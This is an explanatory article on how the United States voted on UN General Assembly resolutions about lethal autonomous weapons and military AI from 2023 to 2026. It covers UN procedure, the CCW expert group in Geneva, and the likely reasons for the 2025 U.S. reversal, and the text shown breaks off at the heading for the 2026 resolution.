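# U.S. votes on UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI

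## How the UN votes on weapons questions, and why the CCW matters

The United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, passed its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems in 2023 and its first on artificial intelligence in the military domain in 2024. The United States voted for the autonomous weapons resolutions in 2023 and 2024 and for the military AI resolution in 2024. It voted against the 2025 resolutions on both subjects.

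Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty on them, describes them as weapons whose strikes are triggered by sensor processing rather than human input. States have never agreed on a legal definition, which was the first reason Iran gave for abstaining in 2023. Some autonomous weapons have existed for years, with narrow limits on what they can target, where they can operate and for how long. The usual example is a ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles, which can work without anything a computer scientist would now call AI.

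The UN uses the phrase "AI in the military domain" for a much wider field than autonomous weapons. It includes logistics software, intelligence analysis and programs that propose targets to an officer who then decides. Most of these systems don't fire weapons. The two subjects overlap where an AI system picks the target and the weapon strikes without anyone's approval, but neither contains the other. States handle them in separate resolutions, with Austria leading on autonomous weapons and the Netherlands and South Korea on military AI. This affects the argument about where to hold talks, because autonomous weapons have had a dedicated expert group in Geneva since 2017 and military AI has nothing comparable.

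### From draft to resolution

A resolution's main sponsor writes the text, negotiates it in informal meetings and then "tables" (formally submits) the draft. Other states can add their names as co-sponsors. Drafts on weapons go to the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, which includes every member state. According to a handbook from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, the committee adopts 50 to 70 resolutions a year, about half of them by consensus. Drafts are expected to pass without a vote unless somebody asks for one.

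Asking for a vote is therefore a mild signal of dissent, but delegations did not always know who had asked. In October 2024 Singapore and South Africa proposed that states share who had requested votes, and Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) said the two countries did not want to "name and shame" anyone. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the United States, Iran and Russia as the states that requested votes on that year's autonomous weapons draft.

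A delegation can also ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph before the vote on the whole draft. Resolutions have preambular paragraphs, which set out context, and numbered operative paragraphs, which decide or request something. Under the committee chapter of the UN General Assembly's *Rules of procedure*, a draft fails if the committee rejects every operative paragraph. That is rare, and separate votes mostly show where the objections lie. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the verbatim record, shows that the committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs of Austria's first draft on 1 November 2023. India cast the only vote against the opening paragraph, which affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons. Russia announced that it would vote against the whole draft and against four of the paragraphs, including the one placing the subject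 on the next session's agenda, and abstain on the others.

Delegations can also give an explanation of vote, a short statement before or after the voting that sets out their reasons and how they read the text. A resolution's sponsor is not allowed to give one. A government can vote yes and use its explanation to narrow what that vote commits it to. At the same 2023 meeting, for example, the United States supported a resolution on managing ammunition stocks but stated its view that an exporting country decides for itself what conditions to attach to a sale, whether or not the buyer agrees. Readers can usually find a government's reasons in the First Committee's verbatim records, because it is the only main committee that has them and delegations are not supposed to repeat their explanations in the plenary unless their vote has changed.

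A draft needs a majority of the yes and no votes to pass in committee; abstentions do not count. Austria's 2023 draft received 164 votes in favour and 5 against, with 8 abstentions, so 85 of the 169 votes counted would have been enough.

The full Assembly, called the plenary, then votes again. Under the Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, the plenary discusses the committee's report only if a third of the members voting think it necessary, so the second vote normally comes without a second debate. Some questions, including international peace and security, need a two-thirds majority in the plenary, but every autonomous weapons resolution has easily exceeded that.

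| Autonomous weapons resolution | First Committee (yes–no–abstain) | Plenary (yes–no–abstain) | U.S. vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (78/241) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Yes |
| 2024 (79/62) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Yes |
| 2025 (80/57) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | No |

The First Committee and plenary tallies never quite match, and the gap doesn't necessarily show a change in support. In 2023 the number of yes votes fell by twelve in seven weeks, most likely because delegations were absent three days before Christmas. The United Nations' *First Committee list of draft proposals for the 78th session* (2023) shows that all five First Committee resolutions that went to a plenary vote on 22 December lost between 8 and 12 yes votes, on subjects as different as cyber security and the victims of nuclear testing. Most of the resolutions on which the plenary had voted on 4 December gained yes votes.

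The date was also late because Austria's draft would cost the UN money, and the Assembly's budget committee, the Fifth, must review any such text before the plenary can adopt it. The United Nations press service reported on 4 December that six First Committee texts were waiting for that reason.

In 2024 the count moved the other way. A forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, names the five states whose yes votes made up the difference: Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. Delegations also make mistakes, and sometimes tell the Secretariat afterwards that they had meant to vote differently, as the Gambia and Haiti did over the Arms Trade Treaty in 2023. The record then includes a note, but the tally doesn't change.

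### What a non-binding resolution can do

General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, except on what members pay into the UN's budgets, but they can assign work to the UN itself. In its first resolution on autonomous weapons, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the Assembly told the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. It also put the subject on its 2024 agenda and asked him to invite comments from the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. The report appeared in August 2024. Human Rights Watch counts 58 submissions in it from more than 73 countries, plus 33 from the Red Cross and civil society groups.

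The 2024 resolution followed up on the report by convening two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025. According to the text reproduced by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, these were to be "in full complementarity with" the Geneva expert group. The 2025 resolution on military AI also convened informal exchanges, in Geneva, according to the United Nations press service.

General Assembly resolutions don't oblige governments to change their weapons, but they can lead to further steps. A report gives delegations something to discuss, and an agenda item gives sponsors a fixed place to bring the next draft. A majority could also convene a conference to negotiate a treaty, which would bind only the states that chose to join. Human Rights Watch blames the lack of a negotiating mandate in the 2024 resolution on strong resistance from a few governments, and singles out Washington. By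 that account, the texts are mild partly because of U.S. bargaining, so U.S. votes in favour may have been for texts the U.S. had helped to weaken.

### The CCW and its expert group

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980. Its rules on specific weapons are in five protocols, which countries accept separately. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Campaigners for rules on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 laser protocol because states banned blinding lasers before armies had used them. A sixth protocol would be the obvious form for a treaty on LAWS negotiated under the CCW.

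The convention has 128 parties, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). That leaves more than 60 UN members outside it. Those states can attend as observers but have no part in the decisions. In a 2025 briefing, available as the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the chair of the expert group urged them to attend or, preferably, to join the convention.

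The parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons since May 2014. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Any party can send a delegation, usually diplomats with military and legal advisers. The group can do only what its mandate allows, and the parties renew or rewrite that mandate at their own meetings, so much of the argument in Geneva is over a few words of it. Under early mandates, the group was to explore options and agree on recommendations. Since the end of 2023 its task has been to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging what kind, so the result could be a treaty or a political declaration. The chair collects those elements in an evolving draft, the "rolling text". In November 2026 the parties extended the talks by two years without committing themselves to binding rules.

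The group's best-known product is a list of eleven nonbinding guiding principles, which the CCW parties endorsed in 2019. The first says that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies fully to all weapons systems, including the potential development and use of LAWS. Another says that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Others cover legal reviews of new weapons and the risk of terrorists acquiring them, and one says that states should avoid describing such systems as if they were people.

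Under the last principle, the CCW is "an appropriate framework" for the issue. This does not rule out other forums, but governments have stretched its meaning. Russia told the First Committee in 2023 that the principles reaffirmed the expert group as the "only and best forum". The United States more cautiously called the convention "uniquely appropriate", citing the range of expertise among its participants.

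### Consensus in Geneva, majority in New York

The CCW parties decide by consensus rather than by vote, so a single objection can block a new protocol, a mandate or the text of a final report. Human Rights Watch accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using this rule to block proposals for treaty negotiations. The Associated Press says that anything the parties do agree on is likely to reflect a low common denominator.

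In the General Assembly in New York, the same objection cannot block a resolution. Russia has voted against all three autonomous weapons resolutions, and all three passed. This is why the choice of forum, which seems procedural, divides governments so sharply. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organizations, wants a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". Human Rights Watch adds that the Assembly could take up issues the Geneva talks have neglected, such as ethics, human rights law and the danger of an arms race.

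There is also a serious case for keeping the talks in the CCW's expert group. Russia argued in 2023 that all the key states doing research and practical work in the field take part in the group, and that it balances humanitarian concerns with legitimate defence interests. A treaty that the main producers of autonomous weapons refuse to join would not cover most of those weapons. Consensus at least keeps these countries in the talks, although it gives them no reason to move quickly.

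Both camps can cite precedents. When the CCW did not produce bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, groups of states concluded their own treaties outside it, in 1997 and 2008. The United States joined neither. In the First Committee of 2023 it abstained on the yearly resolutions supporting them, which passed with 161 and 139 votes in favor. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, is a closer precedent for the present dispute. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the negotiating conference in 2013, and the sponsors took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days. Ten years later Cuba was still complaining in the First Committee that this vote had been premature. A government that relies on its veto in Geneva will have noticed that blocking consensus did not stop the treaty once the text went to the General Assembly.

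The autonomous weapons resolutions defer to the CCW much more than that precedent might suggest. The first operative paragraph of the 2023 text says that states should address the problem "in particular through" the GGE. Russia nonetheless saw in the draft a clear intention to move the subject to the UN. That reading is hard to support from the wording alone, but it is more reasonable as a worry about where yearly resolutions might lead, since *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) also describes the New York consultations as a way to advance slow-moving negotiations.

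By the 2023 votes, the United States had held for years that existing humanitarian law already covered autonomous weapons. That law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. The United States considered a new treaty unnecessary, or at least premature, and in December 2021 its diplomats in Geneva proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. It saw the GGE as the right forum for discussion. It accepted that such weapons call for limits, since a 2012 Pentagon directive had required that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. But it argued that states should first work out how current law applies, and only then ask whether anything is missing. Human Rights Watch regards the U.S. record in Geneva as obstruction, while the U.S. delegation told the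 First Committee in 2023 that it had supported mandates allowing the group to consider every proposal, including binding ones. Both accounts can be accurate, because the group could consider a treaty without having a mandate to negotiate one.

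## Why the United States voted for the autonomous weapons resolutions of 2023 and 2024

Austria and the United States had agreed on some language about autonomous weapons a year before the first vote. In October 2022 the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt delivered a joint statement for 70 UN delegations, including the United States, as Kimball (2022) reported in *Joins Call for Limits on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The delegations expressed concern about autonomy in weapons and wanted people to exert "appropriate control, judgment, and involvement" over the use of force and remain accountable for it. Washington gave up little by joining the statement, because the Pentagon's directive already required appropriate human judgment.

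### The 2023 resolution

In 2023 Austria followed its earlier statement with a draft resolution, L.56, which became resolution 78/241. Its two practical steps were to request a report from the Secretary-General and to put the issue on the 2024 agenda. The United States voted for it in the First Committee on 1 November (164–5–8) and in the plenary on 22 December (152–4–11).

The United States also voted yes on each of the eleven paragraphs that the committee voted on separately, according to the roll calls in the UN General Assembly's verbatim record. Seven of them are fairly representative of what it accepted.

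| Paragraph of L.56 | Subject | Yes–no–abstain | U.S. | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preambular 1 | International law applies to autonomous weapons | 148–1–12 | Yes | Abstained |
| Preambular 6 | Human rights | 148–5–8 | Yes | No |
| Preambular 7 | Regional and other outside meetings | 147–4–11 | Yes | No |
| Operative 1 | Address the problem "in particular through" the GGE | 154–0–12 | Yes | Abstained |
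| Operative 2 | The Secretary-General's report | 150–0–16 | Yes | Abstained |
| Operative 3 | Views of the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry | 152–3–9 | Yes | No |
| Operative 4 | Agenda item for 2024 | 154–3–9 | Yes | No |

No state voted against the paragraph requesting the report, though it drew the most abstentions. South Africa abstained on it because the CCW's expert group was already at work, the parties had given their views there, and the report would cost the UN a substantial sum. South Africa then voted for the resolution as a whole. The United States supported the expert group at least as strongly and could have voted the same way without endangering the text. Poland, a U.S. partner in Geneva, abstained on three preambular paragraphs that the United States voted for.

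### How the United States qualified its vote

Before the committee voted, the U.S. delegate said she was "pleased to support" the draft, although parts of it "could be further refined", and then set out how her government understood it.

The U.S. delegate first discussed the report that, under operative paragraph 2, the Secretary-General would submit to the General Assembly for further consideration. She valued it for what it could contribute to the GGE. She wanted it to be balanced, to include the views of all UN members, and to take a pragmatic view of "opportunities for progress by consensus". The CCW, under which the GGE meets, decides by consensus, so she was in effect asking for a report that would be useful in Geneva. She had no reservation about operative paragraph 3 and welcomed the chance for civil society to comment.

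She called the CCW a "uniquely appropriate" forum because diplomatic, military, legal, technical and policy experts all contribute to it, along with civil society, and said the GGE offered the best opportunity for progress. This went further than operative paragraph 1, where "in particular through" puts the GGE first but allows work in other bodies, though the two positions are compatible as long as no one takes the issue to another body.

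The delegate's firmest statement was that her government opposed a "parallel process" on autonomous weapons and anything else that would weaken the GGE's central role. This limited U.S. support for operative paragraph 4, which put autonomous weapons on the Assembly's agenda for 2024. The United States accepted another discussion in the Assembly but warned that it would not accept the agenda item as the start of a second set of talks.

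She also said that the time was not right to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument. L.56 did not call for one, so her reservation can only have been meant for later drafts. South Korea similarly warned against "an arbitrary deadline", probably referring to the Secretary-General's call that summer for states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

The United States had offered an alternative in March 2023, when it submitted draft articles to the GGE with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The seven governments held that existing humanitarian law already contains the necessary limits, and the articles spell out how its rules apply to autonomous weapons. On this approach, a weapon that cannot be aimed at fighters rather than civilians is unlawful, whether or not it is autonomous, because the law forbids indiscriminate attacks by any means. The articles add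 practical measures to help armed forces comply, such as testing, training, and limits on the area and time in which a weapon operates. Argentina and several other countries had proposed a more ambitious option, an additional CCW protocol with new prohibitions and regulations.

The U.S. delegate called the articles the best vehicle for progress and said this work "must be done before a legally binding instrument could be responsibly negotiated". That order is defensible, because negotiators can hardly fill gaps in the law before they agree where the gaps are. But she did not say how much clarification would be enough or who would decide, so a government that never wanted a treaty could give the same explanation every year.

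Other countries that voted yes had reservations similar to those of the United States. Australia's explanation made the same points, in places in almost the same words, and Japan and South Korea also gave priority to the GGE. Poland said the draft tied the subject to the GGE "in a satisfactory manner". That link was partly the result of bargaining. Türkiye, which abstained, mentioned amendments to the draft that emphasized the CCW's role.

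Other supporters read the resolution differently. Indonesia called it a crucial step towards a dialogue that included states outside the CCW. Egypt hoped that the UN Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body open to every UN member, would also take up the subject. The draft could win 164 votes partly because it didn't require these two groups to settle their disagreement in 2023. It called for a report and an agenda item, which could lead to further work in Geneva or elsewhere.

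### The 2024 resolution

Austria's second text, draft L.77, made that harder. The United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts* reports that Austria, introducing the draft for a group of sponsors, said it built on the previous year's resolution and responded to the Secretary-General's report. The draft added international criminal law to the law that applies to autonomous weapons and reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The main change was two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025. Stop Killer Robots welcomed them in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* as the first such talks to include all states.

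The United States voted for L.77 in the committee on 5 November 2024 (161–3–13) and again on 2 December, when the plenary adopted it as resolution 79/62 (166–3–15).

Reaching Critical Will lists an explanation of vote that the United States gave in 2024 "on behalf of a group of states", but does not include the names of the group's members or their reasons. The resolution and the U.S. delegate's 2023 remarks are therefore the only basis for judging how far the 2024 vote fits the U.S. position of the year before.

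The consultations were closer to a parallel process than anything in the first resolution. A majority in the Assembly had decided that governments should discuss the same weapons in a different city, with a different membership. But the meetings would be short and informal, as a complement to the GGE, and participants would have no mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots complained that unnamed "highly-militarised states" had got the text narrowed.

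A government could reasonably argue that two days of talks do not amount to a process, but this argument defends Australia better than the United States. In 2023 Australia had opposed parallel processes "that would be detrimental" to the work in the CCW, which allows for harmless ones. The U.S. delegate had rejected a parallel process without that condition. The most likely explanation is that Washington cared more about where states would negotiate than about where they would talk, and the 2024 text made no concession on negotiation.

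The votes on single paragraphs suggest that the consultations made other governments uneasy. In the committee, operative paragraphs 7 to 11 each drew between 18 and 20 abstentions, while the other operative paragraphs voted on separately drew between 8 and 12. The consultations, as the main new element in the text, probably account for much of the difference. Twenty-four states voted against paragraph 9 or abstained on it, compared with 16 on the resolution as a whole, so some delegations almost certainly supported the resolution but not that paragraph. Reaching Critical Will gives only totals, so it is unclear whether the United States was one of those delegations.

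The United States voted for the 2024 resolution when it could have abstained alongside several NATO members. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine among the states that abstained in the plenary. All six had voted yes in the committee in 2023. The war in Ukraine had given them good reason to be wary of limits on weapons they might need. The forum may also have mattered, at least to Poland, which had argued in 2023 that bodies other than the GGE often lacked expertise and did not balance humanitarian concerns against military necessity.

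### Other governments that preferred the CCW

Seven states that held some version of the view that the CCW is the right forum voted in five different ways over the two years, so this view alone did not determine how a government voted.

| State | Its view of the forum | Committee, November 2023 | Plenary, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CCW "uniquely appropriate" | Yes | Yes |
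| Australia | CCW "most appropriate" | Yes | Yes |
| Poland | CCW "most appropriate" | Yes | Abstained |
| China | CCW "the proper venue" | Abstained | Abstained |
| Türkiye | CCW "the right forum" | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | GGE already covers the full range of concerns | No | Abstained |
| Russia | GGE "the only and best forum" | No | No |

China abstained in 2023 because it thought new discussions in the General Assembly would damage the existing ones, and because the draft blurred the difference between autonomous weapons and lethal autonomous weapons. Türkiye withheld its support because, even after the amendments, it still saw a risk of "a parallel and competing process", the same danger the United States had named. India softened its vote to an abstention in 2024, but its reason, according to the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)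 Conventional Weapons Cluster* (2024), was still that the GGE was dealing with the subject comprehensively.

Russia's statements were the most like the U.S. ones, but it voted against the resolutions. Both governments said that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, wanted discussion to stay in the GGE, and did not want to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 the United States said it was too early for one. Russia told the committee that it opposed any legally binding instrument on these weapons and any moratorium on developing or using them. It also said that existing law "does not need to be updated", though it was willing to discuss in the GGE how states should apply that law.

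The United States and Russia also differed on the weapons. Russia complained that L.56 focused one-sidedly on risks, arguing that autonomous weapons could do some tasks better than human operators and with fewer errors. It thought the draft gave too much weight to ethics and human rights, and voted against the paragraph on human rights. The United States voted for that paragraph and did not object to the emphasis on risk.

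Russia abstained on operative paragraph 1, although it gives the GGE priority, because putting one forum first implies that there are others, and Russia recognized only the GGE. The United States was satisfied with the GGE having priority.

By 2024 Russia had hardened its position. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) described the goal of L.77 as unacceptable and said the 2023 resolution had shared it. Russia voted against four of eleven paragraphs in 2023 and ten of nineteen in 2024, including operative paragraphs 7 to 12. One of the ten was the first line of the preamble, which, in the text published by the UN General Assembly, only recalls the previous year's resolution. Russia cast the only vote against that line in the committee, where the tally was 146 to 1.

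### Is preferring the CCW a way of blocking?

Human Rights Watch accuses the United States and others of using the CCW's consensus rule to block treaty negotiations. It also notes that many of the states that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained were investing heavily in military AI and autonomous weapons. The United States was too, but it voted yes, so investment does not predict how a country votes in the General Assembly. It may better predict what a country will accept in the CCW talks in Geneva. Brazil, which chaired the GGE in 2022 and 2023, told the First Committee that states with ambitions to develop these weapons wanted to understand their possibilities before committing to restrictive rules. Egypt blamed the lack of results on some states' "misguided belief" that they could keep absolute dominance in the field.

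In 2023, the United States based its answer on expertise and results. Its delegate pointed to more than 15 substantive proposals in two years, some of them for binding instruments, and said the United States had encouraged constructive engagement on all of them. Russia made the related argument that the leading military powers take part in the GGE, and that argument supports the U.S. case just as well.

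The GGE's results lend that case some support. Japan singled out for praise the group's 2023 agreement that states must not use LAWS that are incapable of complying with humanitarian law. Brazil thought it "no small achievement" that the members had agreed on a framework combining prohibitions and regulations. In 2024 the chair introduced the rolling text. Egypt nonetheless called the progress "quite minimal", and the agreement Japan praised is modest, since it is already illegal to use a weapon that cannot be used lawfully. L.77 included the same principle in 2024, which is some evidence that work in New York can build on work in Geneva without displacing it.

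The U.S. delegate had listed civil society among the contributors who made the CCW uniquely appropriate, but this part of the argument was weaker by the end of 2024. At the CCW's annual meeting that November, delegations spent almost all of the first day on the rules of procedure, as they had the year before, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*. Russia would confirm the rules only on conditions that limited the participation of nongovernmental organizations. Stop Killer Robots complained that the need for consensus let a few states restrict what observers could attend and say, although campaigners were admitted to the substantive sessions on the second and third days. The General Assembly, by contrast, had decided by majority vote to invite comments from civil society, despite Russia's vote against that paragraph.

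A state can prefer the CCW without trying to block a treaty. Pakistan also wanted the talks to stay in the GGE and to produce a new protocol with prohibitions and regulations. Argentina had proposed such a protocol and described the CCW as a key tool. Both differed from the United States on when negotiations should take place.

The U.S. votes suggest that the government was not interested only in obstruction. It could have voted no with Russia or abstained with China, and in 2023 it supported every paragraph. But a yes vote required little of the United States, because neither resolution committed it to negotiate anything and both would have passed easily without it.

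The U.S. motive for waiting matters less because Russia said there should be no treaty at all. The CCW works by consensus, so Russia could block negotiations there even if the United States, which said a treaty might come later, had decided that the preparatory work was done and was ready to negotiate. As long as Washington insisted on that forum, its policy of waiting had much the same effect as Russia's refusal.

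## The vote against the autonomous weapons resolution in 2025, and the talks and votes of 2026

The two days of consultations that the General Assembly had ordered in 2024 took place in New York in May 2025. Russia's delegate later complained that only a limited number of states had taken part and that these had repeated familiar positions, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Russia had voted against the resolution that set up the consultations, so its assessment is hardly neutral. The Assembly noted the consultations "with appreciation" in its next resolution. Neither Russia nor the Assembly mentioned what the United States contributed. The "parallel process" that Washington had warned against in 2023 did not follow, and Austria's next draft did not ask for another round in New York.

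### The 2025 resolution

Austria and 20 other states tabled that draft, L.41, in October 2025. It had only four operative paragraphs, while the 2024 resolution had at least twelve. In the version the General Assembly adopted as resolution 80/57, the first paragraph encourages states to hold further exchanges on autonomous weapons, and the second stresses the urgent need to deal with them in the context of the CCW and bring more states into that convention. The fourth puts the subject on the agenda for 2026.

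The resolution's third paragraph caused most of the disagreement. In it, the Assembly calls on the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The GGE was already drafting those elements.

The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November, and the plenary adopted it on 1 December. The United States voted no both times, as did Russia.

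The U.S. delegation gave an explanation of vote on L.41, according to Reaching Critical Will, which lists the speakers but not their reasons. In 2024 the United States had explained its vote on behalf of a group of states. In 2025 the United Kingdom spoke for a group, and the United States also spoke separately. The written U.S. statements that year on nuclear weapons, regional disarmament and other disarmament issues do not discuss L.41. The likely reasons for the reversal therefore have to be inferred from the wording of L.41, U.S. conduct in Geneva, and U.S. votes on other subjects.

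### How far the new wording explains the vote

The U.S. votes follow the wording on negotiations closely.

| First Committee | Main request | Wording on negotiations | U.S. vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General | No call for them | Yes |
| 2024 | Two days of consultations in New York | No mandate for them | Yes |
| 2025 | CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument | "with a view to future negotiations" | No |
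| 2026 | CCW parties to begin negotiating | "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | No |

In 2023, the United States thought it was too early to negotiate a treaty. If it still thought so, it had reason to dislike paragraph 3 and a preamble paragraph in which the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's calls to start negotiating a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations.

In other ways, the 2025 text suited the United States better than the one it had supported a year earlier. It asked for no new meetings in New York and left the drafting to the GGE, the forum the United States preferred. The sponsors also made a legal concession. Their October draft, like the 2024 draft, included international criminal law in the list of rules that apply to autonomous weapons, but the adopted text leaves it out.

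Even paragraph 3 set no date for negotiations and did not specify that the instrument should be binding. Any negotiations in the CCW would also need U.S. agreement.

The votes on single paragraphs suggest that the United States could have responded more mildly than by voting against the resolution. In the committee, paragraph 3 drew five votes against and 13 abstentions, more opposition than any of the other ten paragraphs voted on separately. The resolution as a whole drew five votes against and eight abstentions, so some governments that would not endorse paragraph 3 probably voted for the resolution anyway, as South Africa had done in 2023.

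Of the eleven paragraphs put to a vote, five received no votes against them. These included the one affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons and the one encouraging further exchanges. The United States therefore voted against the resolution as a whole without voting against any of these five. The new wording explains why it would object to paragraph 3, but not why it opposed the whole text.

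### Whether U.S. policy on the weapons had changed

At the time of the vote, formal U.S. military policy on autonomous weapons was still the Pentagon directive that the Biden administration had updated in 2023. President Trump ordered a new version in June 2026, to be completed within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September.

The best evidence of a harder line comes from Geneva in September 2026, ten months after the vote. On 4 September, as the GGE was finishing its text, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian opposition might prevent agreement. The next day, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible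 treaty.

Three weeks later the *Washington Post* reported what the agreement had cost. Citing three people with knowledge of the talks and documents it had seen, the newspaper said that U.S. and Russian diplomats had pushed through heavy cuts on the last day. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a summary for China's state news agency Xinhua, lists three of the provisions they removed:

- a requirement that the systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
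- a requirement to take ethics into account when using AI weapons
- human review, before a strike, of military targets that an AI system had identified

The meeting was closed, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. According to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), this final stage lasted about 15 hours.

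Not all of the three cuts indicate a change of policy. A rule that a person must review each target before a strike would come close to banning lethal autonomous weapons, and the United States had never accepted a ban. The Pentagon's standard requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, which a commander can exercise when deciding to launch the weapon rather than each time it selects a target.

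Removing "predictable" and "reliable" is harder to reconcile with the earlier U.S. position. The U.S.-backed draft articles of 2023 included measures, such as testing, that largely serve to make a weapon's behaviour predictable. 谭 also notes that several provisions of the 2023 Pentagon directive resemble what the diplomats cut. The administration may have wanted to keep these standards in national policy, where it could change them, and out of a text that might become a treaty. Or it may have wanted weaker standards. The new directive should help to settle which explanation is right.

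The U.S. position on whether there should be a treaty looks much the same as before. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that the United States and Russia prefer open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. This is consistent with the code of conduct that U.S. diplomats proposed in 2021. A change in U.S. weapons policy is therefore a weak explanation for the November 2025 vote, although such a change may well have been under way by September 2026.

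### A wider change in U.S. voting

At the 2025 session, the United States also called for a more efficient UN, one of the administration's priorities according to its *Explanation of vote* (2025) on nuclear weapons. The delegation voted against creating an expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament because of its cost, and asked governments to submit their yearly nuclear resolutions only every two or three years.

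A separate U.S. *Explanation of vote*, on regional disarmament, objected to language about gender, diversity and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, which the delegation called "soft global governance". It named 22 drafts containing text that the United States rejected on these or related grounds, and L.41 was not among them. The delegation introduced both lists with "including", so L.41's absence doesn't prove that the United States had no objection to its wording.

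However, the text of L.41 gives little support for that kind of objection. It mentions neither gender nor the development goals. It calls for "inclusive" discussions and "equitable" participation by developing countries, but the U.S. complaint was mainly about the participation of women and gender and geographical representation. The U.S. could also object to such language without voting no, since the committee adopted several of the 22 drafts without a vote, including the yearly resolution on the CCW.

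Cost does not explain the U.S. vote any better. L.41 did not call for a report from the Secretary-General or extra UN meetings, and the United States had voted for the costlier 2023 text.

A broader objection to the UN's role fits the vote better. The United States also voted against the separate resolution on military AI at the same session, and in another *Explanation of vote* it said that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It did not apply that statement to L.41, but the two subjects overlap, and a paragraph in L.41's preamble refers to the previous year's military AI resolution. Two states voted against that paragraph in the committee.

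The United States was also more willing in 2025 to vote no alone. It cast the only vote against the resolution supporting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which passed the committee by 172–1–4. It said it opposed the resolution because several paragraphs contradicted U.S. policy or concerned matters under review, and added that it was not currently seeking to ratify the treaty.

On 29 October 2026, the United States opposed six of the drafts on conventional weapons that the First Committee voted on, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026).

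| Draft, October 2026 | Yes–no–abstain | States voting no |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit trade in small arms | 178–1–0 | United States |
| Improvised explosive devices | 176–1–2 | United States |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 151–1–25 | United States |
| Cluster munitions convention | 138–1–38 | United States |
| Anti-personnel mine ban | 158–2–20 | United States, Russia |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 163–5–9 | United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel, North Korea |

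The small arms vote is the most striking. Japan, Colombia and South Africa sponsor the resolution every year, and the Assembly had adopted it without a vote from 2022 to 2025. It urges governments to carry out a 2001 programme against illegal trafficking; the programme is not a treaty. The UN's meeting record gives no reason for the U.S. vote. The complaints of 2025 could apply, since the draft refers to sustainable development and plans further UN meetings, but this is a guess. The United States abstained on the mines and cluster munitions resolutions as recently as 2023 and now opposes both.

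Given these votes, the U.S. reversal on autonomous weapons was probably not only about autonomous weapons. But the U.S. did not oppose every draft. Another draft on small arms, about helping states stop trafficking and collect illegal weapons, passed that day without a vote, and a decision on managing ammunition drew no votes against.

The most likely explanation for the 2025 vote is that the United States objected to the phrase "future negotiations" and, as part of this wider change, had become more willing to vote against a whole resolution because of an objection. In 2023, it might have voted yes and stated the objection in an explanation of its vote, as it did with its other reservations.

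### The 2026 resolution

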